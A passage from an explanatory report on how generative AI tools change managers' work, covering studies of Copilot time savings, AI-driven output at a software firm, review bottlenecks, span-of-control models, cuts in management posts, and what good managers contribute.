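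An earlier version of the paper reported a saving of 3.6 hours, or 31%, and that figure is still easy to find. It was based on a similar average saving of 1.3 hours across everyone offered Copilot, but attributed the whole saving to people who used it in more than half of the weeks. An average of 1.3 hours becomes 3.6 if about 36% of workers were regular users and nobody else saved any time. Occasional users probably saved some, which would make the figure too high.

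Time in meetings barely changed, although people used Copilot there more than anywhere else. In the earlier version, workers spent 5.2 hours a week in video meetings before the trial, and access to Copilot changed that by about five minutes. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people can on their own change how they handle their inbox, but need their colleagues' agreement to change a meeting. The typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot, so the trial can't show what happens when a whole department has it. Meetings may also have become more useful, so people saw no reason to cut them.

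Dillon and colleagues also detected no change in how many tasks people did or what kind. The logs did not record the content of anyone's work, so they would not have shown better decisions or an extra conversation with a struggling colleague. For a manager, 1.4 hours a week is enough for two more half-hour meetings.

Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft at the time, and the company reviewed the paper for privacy, though the researchers had full control over the results. Random assignment makes the main finding hard to bias, and Microsoft is unlikely to have wanted the result on meetings. The age of the tool is a bigger limitation. Assistants in late 2023 could summarise and draft, while a current agent can also answer messages and book rooms, so the savings may be larger now.

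The effects will probably vary a great deal between firms. At one firm, workers with access used Copilot in 6.3% of weeks on average, and at another in 75%. A worker's firm predicted their use better than their previous work habits did. Training or management may explain the difference, but the researchers could not observe either.

### Less project management, more coding

People who save time don't necessarily spend it on managing. In *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024) studied programmers on open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and improve. The maintainers of these projects both write code and manage. GitHub, which hosts many of these projects, gave the developers of highly ranked ones free use of its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot. The researchers compared them with developers who did not get it free. The study followed 187,489 developers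 every week from July 2022, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *GenAI and the nature of work* (2025).

Developers with free access to GitHub Copilot wrote more code and did 24.9% less project management, MIT Sloan reports. The effect was strongest in the first year, according to an interview with the researchers in GitHub's *Inside the research*. Two of the five researchers worked for Microsoft and GitHub, which sell Copilot.

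The assistant made coding easier, and developers did more of it. This does not fit well with the "subtraction effect" that HEC Paris expects, in which AI takes over routine work and executives spend more time on leadership. A manager given a tool that is good at analysis may do more analysis instead. But the developers may also have needed less project management, because each could solve more problems without asking anyone. Maintainers of open-source projects also have much more freedom to choose their tasks than most managers.

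### A company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized business software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their productivity within twelve months. The company measured productivity in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they go in. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

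| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

The company reached its target in the tenth month, but AI may not account for all of the increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and then with that of other developers in the same month whose AI use had not changed. They found that a developer's own use of AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once in early 2026, and could have come from shared AI tools, such as automated reviewers, or from something unrelated. The effect of AI therefore lies between 1.5 times and the full 2.09 times.

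Developers' output rose only about 12% when they first used AI, and the gain grew with use. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output within nine months, while light users gained nothing. Some of that difference may exist because people with a lot to do use the tools more. The gains were clear in newer code but too small to distinguish from chance in code the company had started before 2022.

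People do not seem to have responded to the pull request target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, although such targets encourage this, just as the quota for AI queries at the Chinese medical-device company encouraged pointless queries. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, and new features and bug fixes grew faster than pull requests as a whole. He and colleagues caution that this is evidence against gaming but does not measure the value of the extra code.

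Pull requests across the company tripled, but the number of reviewers rose only by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped by sending more work to AI reviewers. The typical human reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month, as before, but approved twice as many without comment. Such quick approvals make it hard to say who decided. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, which is reassuring, but reversals are a crude sign of quality because they would miss code that works today and is hard to maintain in two years.

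Managers produced about 86% more pull requests when they adopted AI, compared with 27 to 42% more for engineers, depending on rank. The sample included only 42 managers. According to He and colleagues, AI probably let managers who had written little code start contributing again, which makes them something like the player-coaches in Dorsey and Botha's plan. Nobody measured what these managers did less of, so the time may have come from faster paperwork or from spending less time with their staff.

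Spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. That is about $19 per pull request, excluding staff time. The company was enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on spending on it, so gains at most other companies are likely to be smaller.

### Why savings stall

More pull requests do not necessarily mean more finished products. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended. It matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of all three generations.

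| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions given to users) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gain to the stages that people still do, such as reviewing changes and launching the product. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and at zero neither can replace the other, as with left and right shoes.

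A simplified version shows what 0.25 implies. Let X be the amount of code and H the human work of reviewing and releasing it, both starting at 1 and equally important. The standard formula for output is then:

output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the amount of code, X, rises to 2.8 and human work, H, stays at 1, output rises only 24%. Even with unlimited code, it would rise only 26%. If X rises to 2.8 and the company also doubles the human work, output reaches about 2.3 times its starting level. Once AI has sped up drafting, adding a second reviewer therefore raises output far more than speeding up drafting further. The equal weights are invented, but output has some limit whenever people do a necessary stage at their old speed.

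The researchers also found that new apps became more common in three of four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may take time to find them. The data exclude software that companies build for internal use and measure quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads.

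Work often has to wait for a manager's review, so decisions can take longer when AI helps staff write proposals faster. Suppose a manager can review an average of ten proposals a week and receives an average of eight. If proposals arrive at random and some take much longer to review than others, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time from submission to decision as 1 / (10 − 8), or half a week. If staff use AI to write nine proposals a week, the average rises to one week, and at nine and a half it rises to two.

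Asking a model to review the proposals shortens the queue, as it did at He's company. The manager can also ask for fewer proposals, let staff decide small matters themselves, or set rules for common cases. AI makes these last three remedies more urgent, though none of them requires it.

Coordination limits the gain in a similar way. If a sales team prepares its forecast in an hour instead of a day, the production plan still has to wait for the factory's figures. The company benefits from the time saved only if somebody schedules the planning meeting earlier, and the people who saved the time rarely have the authority to do that.

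### How many people one manager can help

The economist Luis Garicano offered an influential explanation of hierarchy in 2000. As Demirer and colleagues summarise it, less knowledgeable workers handle routine tasks and pass exceptions to a manager who knows more. In this account, a company needs managers because teaching every worker to solve rare problems would be wasteful.

Suppose each worker meets one problem a week and solves a share z of them. The manager spends h weeks on each of the others. A manager with n workers then receives n × (1 − z) problems a week, which take n × h × (1 − z) weeks to deal with. The manager is fully occupied when that equals one, so:

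span = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

If each problem takes the manager half a week (h = 0.5) and workers solve 80% of them (z = 0.8), a manager can supervise 1 / (0.5 × 0.2) = 10 workers. If a language model helps workers solve 90%, the manager can supervise 1 / (0.5 × 0.1) = 20, because each worker passes up half as many problems. A company with 5,000 front-line staff would then need 264 managers in three levels instead of 556 in four.

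This is the best theoretical reason to expect flatter companies, but the result depends on everything else staying the same.

| What changes | Span |
|---|---|
| Workers solve 80% of problems | 10 |
| Workers solve 90%, and nothing else changes | 20 |
| Workers solve 90%, but the remaining problems take twice as long | 10 |
| Workers solve 90%, but each meets twice as many problems | 10 |
| Workers solve 90%, and each person also needs two hours of the manager's week | 10 |

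The third row is likely wherever the model solves the easy problems, because the manager then sees only the hard ones. The fourth would fit He's company, since people who produce twice as much also run into more problems. The last row adds the time managers spend on each person regardless of problems, such as weekly meetings, reviews and training. With the same two hours included, the span at 80% would have been between six and seven, so it rises by about half instead of doubling. With all three complications, the span falls to four.

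If a model also prepares each problem so well that the manager needs only a quarter of a week for it, the span at 90% rises to 40. A company can estimate its own figures by counting for a month how many questions reach each manager and how long they take, then counting again after staff have had the tool for a while.

The formula also treats every problem that stays with the worker as solved. If a worker accepts a wrong answer from a language model, the manager's workload falls exactly as it would if the answer were right. Garicano's model also leaves out disagreements between workers, although the number of pairs who might disagree rises from 45 in a team of ten to 190 in a team of twenty.

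### What employers advertise for

If companies expected AI to take over managerial work, they might stop looking for people who can do it. *Skill Deprioritization* tests this using job advertisements from 1,820 listed American companies in the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The researchers counted the advertisements that asked for each of ten managerial skills, and compared companies in industries where language models can do much of the work with companies in less exposed industries.

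| Skill | Change at exposed companies, relative to others | Clearly more than chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing work into tasks | −23% | Yes |
| Monitoring performance | −23% | Yes |
| Coordination | −21% | Yes |
| Dealing with operational problems | −19% | Yes |
| Resolving conflicts | −20% | No |
| Designing incentives | −14% | No |
| Matching people and resources to tasks | −9% | No |
| Recruiting and staffing | +18% | No |

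The researchers conclude that demand for task allocation and conflict resolution was more stable, but the table supports this only weakly. The estimated fall for conflict resolution is about as large as the fall for coordination, but the estimate is less precise. The fall is not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that companies wanted mediators as much as before.

Falls of a fifth within a year are also surprisingly large for a tool that few companies had built into their work. The researchers interpreted these falls as a sign of what firms expected AI to do, and found that the effects grew after GPT-4 came out. But technology and finance companies depend heavily on language-based work, and many technology companies were cutting back in 2023 after hiring too many people during the pandemic. The comparison can't fully separate the effects of an industry's exposure to AI from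 those of other troubles it had at the time.

The paper also argues that managers will have wider spans. It extends Garicano's formula by accounting for the fact that delays in a queue depend on how much the manager's time per decision varies, as well as on the average. If AI reduces that variation, a manager can take on more people before anyone waits longer. But a model that handles routine questions and leaves a few very difficult ones could increase the variation. The researchers did not measure spans, so wider spans remain a prediction.

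### Cuts caused by AI and cuts attributed to it

Companies were flattening before language models arrived. Among the roughly 3,000 large American firms that Puranam and his colleagues studied, the number of managers per employee fell after the adoption of Slack and Jira between 2010 and 2019. Gallup found an average of 12.1 people per manager in 2025, nearly 50% more than in its first measurement in 2013, and that period includes many years before ChatGPT. A company that removed a layer of management in 2026 may have been continuing this trend, correcting earlier over-hiring or saving money in a bad year, even if it cited AI, which is a more attractive explanation to give investors.

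Even when AI is the real reason, a company may have cut posts because software already does the work or because executives expect that it will. Anyone who wants to copy the decision can inspect a working system in the first case, but in the second the remaining staff have to do the work until the system exists.

Block's cuts look more like the second case, at least for its managers. The company laid off about 40% of its staff in February 2026. Weeks later, Dorsey and Botha still described the system meant to replace middle management as at an early stage, so it can't have been doing the departed managers' work in February. Other AI tools may already have been saving time elsewhere in the company.

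Better results at Block would not settle the matter by themselves either. If a company cuts 40% of its staff and its profit stays the same, its profit per employee rises by two-thirds (1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67), whether or not it uses AI. More informative measures would be whether Block launches products faster than before, whether faults and customer complaints have increased, and how many of the lost jobs it has refilled or given to contractors. Similar payments companies that kept their managers would provide a comparison.

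A company can make the same comparison internally. In an invented example, one division adopts an AI system and goes from 60 managers to 40, while a similar division without it goes from 60 to 48 over the same year. The system accounts for at most eight of the twenty lost posts, because twelve would probably have gone anyway. The company also needs to know who now does the work of those eight managers. If each of the division's 400 team members spends an extra three hours a week arranging schedules and settling disputes, they take on 1,200 hours of management work a week, equivalent to 30 full-time posts, compared with the eight saved.

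Gartner forecast that by the end of 2026 one in five organisations would use AI to remove over half of their middle-management posts. A fair test of this forecast would need the number of managers before and after, and evidence that an AI system had taken over some of their work. Counting lay-off announcements can't test it, because an announcement shows only the reason the company gave.

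## What is lost when human managers go

A company can count the hours its managers spent on schedules and reports, but it may notice some of their contributions only after they leave. Economists have tried to measure what managers contribute by following workers who change bosses. If the same people produce more, or stay longer, under one manager than another, the manager is probably part of the reason.

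### Three studies of good managers

*The Value of Bosses* (Lazear, Shaw and Stanton, 2012) followed 23,878 workers and 1,940 bosses at a large service company from 2006 to 2010. The workers dealt with customers at a computer, which timed every transaction. They changed bosses several times a year, so the researchers could separate a boss's effect from the workers' own ability.

Replacing a boss at the 10th percentile with one at the 90th raised a team's output by about 12 transactions an hour, more than the roughly 10 a typical worker handled. Nine people with a good boss did about as much work as ten with a bad one. At any given time, workers were also 12% less likely to leave under a boss one standard deviation better than average. The company already had software that measured everyone's speed, and its bosses did little hiring or assigning of tasks. The researchers think the good ones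 were better at teaching and motivating.

Every team in the study had a boss, so it could only compare bosses with each other. To estimate what an average boss contributes, Lazear and colleagues had to assume that a boss at the 10th percentile adds as much as a worker at the 90th. On that assumption, the average boss accounts for 18 of a team's roughly 100 transactions an hour.

The same estimates provide some support for larger teams. In the researchers' model, a boss's effect on each worker is proportional to 1/N^0.3, where N is team size, because some teaching reaches everyone at once and some reaches one person at a time. If the company merged two teams of nine and removed one boss, the remaining boss's effect on each worker would be about 19% smaller (2^−0.3 ≈ 0.81). The merged team would handle about 7 fewer transactions an hour, out of some 200. With the removed boss's pay, the company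 could hire one and a half to two workers, who would handle 15 to 20. The company never tried this, and the case for merging would be weaker in a job where bosses also assign work and settle disputes.

In *People Management Skills, Employee Attrition, and Manager Rewards*, Hoffman and Tadelis (2021) studied a large high-tech firm, where output is hard to measure, using a confidential survey in which employees rated their managers on things like trustworthiness and coaching. In the paper's 2018 draft, moving from a manager at the 10th percentile of these ratings to one at the 90th predicted a 60% fall in staff turnover.

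People who are about to resign may rate their managers lower. The researchers therefore also studied employees who joined later, using the ratings their managers had received before those employees arrived. The link between ratings and turnover remained. But highly rated managers did not consistently improve their staff's performance scores, pay growth or chances of promotion, so a company that looked only at those figures could remove its best people managers without noticing.

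*Making the Invisible Hand Visible* (Minni, 2025) uses ten years of records on more than 200,000 office workers and 30,000 managers at a consumer goods multinational. It defines "high-flyers" as the 26% of managers whom the firm had promoted into management at an early age. The firm regularly rotates managers between teams, and workers have no say in who arrives. Minni compared teams that went from an ordinary manager to a high-flyer with teams that went from one ordinary manager to another.

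Seven years later, workers who had gained a high-flyer manager were earning 13% more and had made 40% more sideways moves, for example from customer service to logistics. Those moves explained 64% of the pay gain. Field sales staff also sold more after three years, so the managers were not just getting their workers raises. High-flyers spent 19% more time in one-to-one meetings, and their effect was larger when they worked in the same office as the employee.

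The two studies of output found different results for how long a good boss's influence lasts. At the service company, about a quarter of it remained a year after worker and boss parted. At the multinational it lasted for years, and workers who later lost a high-flyer suffered no matching harm. This is probably because encouragement wears off, while workers keep benefiting from a job that suits them. This is an argument for having fewer managers, provided that the company keeps the good ones and has every employee work under one of them for a time early on.

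Software could also suggest sideways moves by comparing skills with vacancies, but at the multinational, listing openings was evidently not enough to get people to try them. The company already had an internal platform for finding projects and roles, and staff who had worked for high-flyers were keener to use it.

### What people tell someone they trust

Toyota asks its assembly workers to suggest improvements, including ones that might make their own jobs unnecessary. *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities* (Gibbons and Henderson, 2012) describes how a worker can offer an idea or hide it from everyone, and a supervisor can adopt it without cutting jobs or use it to cut them. A worker who expects lay-offs will keep quiet, so even a model that reads every message in the factory won't find the idea.

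Gibbons and Henderson use Toyota as an illustration and don't measure how much is lost through silence. Minni's results are consistent with the argument, since good managers talked more with individuals and did better when they shared an office, but the study doesn't show what anyone said. *The megamanager era* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that one in three personnel leaders thought AI-driven restructuring had caused their organisations to lose critical knowledge that the remaining staff could not replace. This is the leaders' opinion, and knowledge that was never recorded is hard to count.

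Many managers already hear few confidences. Harter reports in *Span of Control*, an article for the polling company Gallup, that only 16% of nearly 15,000 employees called their last conversation with their manager extremely meaningful. Some people might also confide more readily in a machine, which won't gossip or think less of them. An employee who is struggling with drink, for example, may find it easier to type that to a machine than to tell the person who decides their bonus.

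But the employee usually needs something to change, such as a lighter month or a different shift. Nobody can arrange that if the AI system keeps the admission private, and if the system tells someone who can, the employee is back to deciding whether to trust that person. An AI system may therefore be useful for rehearsing a difficult admission and explaining what help is available, but the employee still needs somebody trustworthy with the authority to help.

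### Promises that depend on a person

A manager promises to back an analyst for promotion next year if the analyst takes over a failing project this year. Neither writes this down, partly because they can't define in advance what would count as a good enough job. Economists call this a relational contract, an informal agreement that people keep because breaking it would hurt them later. In *What Do Managers Do?*, Gibbons and Henderson borrow Mintzberg's distinction between deciding what to do and getting the organisation to do it, and argue that managers do the second largely through relational contracts.

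The logic fits in one inequality. Let C be what the manager gains each year while both sides keep their word, D the larger gain in the year the manager breaks a promise, and P the smaller gain in every year after that, when staff do only what their contracts require. Keeping the promise pays if

r < (C − P) / (D − C)

where r is the rate at which the manager discounts the future. It rises with the chance that the relationship will end. In an invented case, C is 10, D is 16 and P is 7, so the promise holds while r is below 3/6, or 0.5. Suppose the manager discounts next year's gains by 10% and has a 10% chance of leaving the job in any year. Then r is (0.1 + 0.1) / 0.9, about 0.22, and the manager keeps the promise. If lay-offs raise the chance of leaving to 30%, r is 0.4 / 0.7, about 0.57, and breaking it pays better.

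A company that announces further cuts every few months can make its remaining managers' promises less reliable. Staff who expect this will be slower to take on a failing project.

Self-interest can undermine a promise, and so can a difference in what the two sides mean by it. When Credit Suisse took control of the American investment bank First Boston, the bankers expected bonuses to match those at rival firms, while the Swiss owners thought bonuses should follow the bank's own performance. For two years the whole industry did badly, so both views led to the same bonuses. In the third year First Boston improved but still trailed its rivals. The owners paid smaller bonuses than competitors did, and many prominent bankers left.

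Lincoln Electric, which makes welding equipment, handled a similar surprise differently. Over several decades, its discretionary bonuses roughly doubled what an average worker earned from piece rates. When losses abroad wiped out record profits at its Cleveland plant, the company chose to base the bonus on Cleveland's profits and borrowed money to pay it.

Managers often forget a promise or move on before it falls due. An agent that logged every promise would help with this, and would let a successor honour it. But a log would not have prevented the quarrel at First Boston, where both sides could have accepted the same words and still expected different payments. Lincoln's case suggests that a promise need not depend on one supervisor, since the company itself kept it. An agent could make an offer to an employee if a named person with a budget takes responsibility for it and will still decide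 what is fair when something unexpected happens.

Many human managers break their word, and a firm would lose little by replacing them. Gibbons and Henderson present the importance of relational contracts as a hypothesis that needs careful testing. Because they chose famous companies, their cases can't show how much an ordinary firm would lose.

### Bending a rule or shielding a team

From the 1980s, the drug company Merck wanted its scientists to publish and attend conferences almost as academics do, but also to find new medicines. According to Gibbons and Henderson, no formula could determine whether a scientist had the balance right. A good supervisor rewarded excellent science even when it had not yet produced a drug. Pharmaceutical firms that tied scientists' careers to their standing outside the company obtained significantly more patents. This supports the policy, but it doesn't show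 how much the supervisors' discretion contributed.

The argument was stronger against older software than it is against language models, which can read a scientist's papers and weigh them without a formula. A supervisor can also refuse when a senior executive wants to cut the budget of a group with no results, which takes no special insight. An agent takes its instructions from the company, and often from the executive the team needs protection from. Unless somebody gives it the authority to refuse, it can only recommend leniency.

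Discretion also lets managers bend rules for their friends but not for others. Hoffman and Tadelis cite research in which workers performed worse under managers with more ethnic bias, and other research in which employees gained financially from having a lenient rater. Minni tested for favouritism among high-flyers, the firm's most promising managers, and found little sign of it. Their staff did not follow them to new posts and, if anything, moved less often into jobs connected with the manager's former colleagues. This is only weak evidence about the firm's other managers.

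Logging every exception, as a warehouse can log corrections to its records, would limit the favouritism. But a manager who lets someone leave early to look after a dying parent may not want to write down why, and may refuse the next request to avoid the form. For small kindnesses, it is probably better to give each manager an allowance, such as a few hours a month per employee, and ask for no explanation.

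### Where senior managers come from

A junior coordinator who chases eight departments for dates learns that the lawyers' "next week" means two weeks, and that the warehouse manager mentions problems only by phone. Ten years later, the coordinator may run a division and know which forecasts to doubt. If an agent collects the dates, the work gets done faster, but no coordinator learns how each department communicates.

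There is good evidence that managers learn from other managers. Chen, Hensel and Yao (2025), in *From Followers to Leaders*, studied managerial teams at a large construction firm and found that working under a high-quality manager raised people's later promotion rate by 13 percentage points. The effect was concentrated among the workers and posts that needed managerial skill most, which suggests that the managers were passing on that skill. The study doesn't show that chasing deadlines teaches it. That claim rests on experience and plausible reasoning, and any loss would take years to appear.

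Cutting management posts also reduces the number of people with the experience to fill senior jobs. Suppose a company fills two senior jobs a year and wants five internal candidates for each, so it needs ten people a year who have run a team. If it has 100 first-level managers who each stay five years, 20 finish that job each year. With 25 managers, only five do. The company can recruit from its competitors instead, but not if they have all made the same cuts.

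Lichtenberg reports an optimistic reply from Neil Thompson, who studies AI and work at MIT. In research with the economist David Autor, Thompson found that when automation removes the parts of a job that need little expertise, pay for the remaining workers tends to rise, because they spend more time on what they do best. Collecting dates looks like that sort of task. But beginners may gain expertise by doing tasks that take little expertise for an experienced manager, and this would not show up in a study of current pay.

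Beginners could also learn faster with a model than without one. A trainee who schedules three projects a year sees three sets of problems, while one who reviews an agent's schedules might see thirty. To learn from them, the trainee would have to predict what will go wrong before seeing the agent's answer, then find out what actually did. An experienced colleague would also have to explain the surprises, which takes time that managers of very large teams don't have.

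Some managers already avoid teaching. *Talent Management* (Friebel and Raith, 2025) shows in a theoretical model that managers rewarded for their own unit's results prefer to keep good employees, and train people less because they might lose them. An AI tutor would not have this motive. A company could also remove it by rewarding managers when their employees move to better jobs elsewhere in the firm.

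### Teams after the cuts

American managers had an average of 12.1 people on their teams in 2025, up from 10.9 a year earlier, according to Gallup figures reported by Harter. The median stayed at five or six, so a minority of very large teams accounts for the rise. Only 13% of managers have 25 or more people.

Those managers may struggle, because nearly all managers also have work of their own. It takes up a median of 40% of their time, which leaves 24 hours of a 40-hour week, not quite enough for a half-hour conversation with each of fifty people. Managers who spend more than 40% of their time on their own work are less engaged, meaning less involved in and enthusiastic about their work, and the gap widens as their teams grow. Harter adds that managers with the most talent for the role cope much better with large teams, though Gallup sells the tests that identify them.

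Other surveys point the same way:

- In Betterworks' survey of 521 personnel and business leaders in the United States and Britain, more than 80% said the manager's job had grown over three years, and 47% said managers now led larger teams, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *Managers face heavier workloads as AI adds pressure*.
- The consulting firm Korn Ferry surveyed over 16,000 professionals, and 61% said they were doing more than one role, as Lin (2026), in *The rise of the 'two-job job'*, reports. Workloads were rising and motivation was falling.
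- In another Korn Ferry survey, of more than 1,300 leaders, 66% expected managers to spend more time helping teams through change than overseeing daily work, according to Lin (2026), in *'Shock absorbers'*.
- Gallup's global measure of employee engagement fell from 23% in 2022 to 20%, and managers' own engagement fell by nine points, as Boyd (2026), in *Broken Promises*, notes.

This doesn't show that removing managers caused the decline. The global figures include companies that made no cuts, and prices, lay-offs and worry about AI could also have lowered morale. HRTechCube's *Workplace Engagement Strains as Middle Management Layer Shrinks* reports gaps in communication, based on Firstup's survey of 1,000 American employees below management level about the effects of having fewer managers. But Firstup sells software for communicating with employees, and a survey of people whose firms had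 made cuts can't show how they would have felt without them.

A company that is cutting managers in stages can produce better evidence from its own records by comparing resignations in teams that have lost a manager with those in similar teams that will lose one six months later. The comparison will be much more reliable if the company chooses at random which teams lose their managers first.

AI could, as people often argue, give the remaining managers more time for their staff, but whether staff see more or less of their manager depends on how many people the company adds to the team. Half-hour weekly conversations with three more people would take more than the 1.4 hours a week that workers saved on email in the Microsoft trial.

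Another reply is that many managers were poor at the job, and some never wanted it. Companies often promote people for long service or good individual work. HR Dive describes a study in which the best predictors of a good manager were skill in economic decisions and the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and no other characteristic was a strong predictor. Companies could choose better managers or ask more of the ones they have. Hoffman and Tadelis cite an experiment in which a chief executive sent store managers a letter saying that reducing staff turnover was important, and turnover fell by a quarter.

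### Coaching by software

Harter thinks giving each person meaningful feedback every week, which can take as little as 15 minutes, matters more than team size. In seven Gallup studies with 44,025 responses, about seven in ten of those who strongly agreed that they had received such feedback in the past week were engaged, compared with one in four of the rest. The gap was similar in small and large teams. Feedback can't explain the whole gap, because people who like their jobs are more likely to find their manager's comments meaningful.

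An AI coach could talk to all fifty members of a large team every week. It could go over goals, remember what each person said last time and point out progress that a busy manager had missed. Praise and emotional support are harder to automate. Li and Bitterly found a large gap in trust between AI and human bosses when it came to emotional support.

The Canadian trial of AI reminders and the Kenyan experiment with an AI adviser don't show whether software can coach as well as a good manager, because neither compared the two over a year. The proposed trial among consultants would be a better test because one group gets a human coach, but it has no results yet.

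A company could test what is lost by giving some teams an AI coach, keeping the manager's weekly conversation for others, and giving a third group both. It should track resignations as well as performance ratings. At the firm Hoffman and Tadelis studied, employees' ratings differed little between good and bad people managers, but fewer employees left the good ones.
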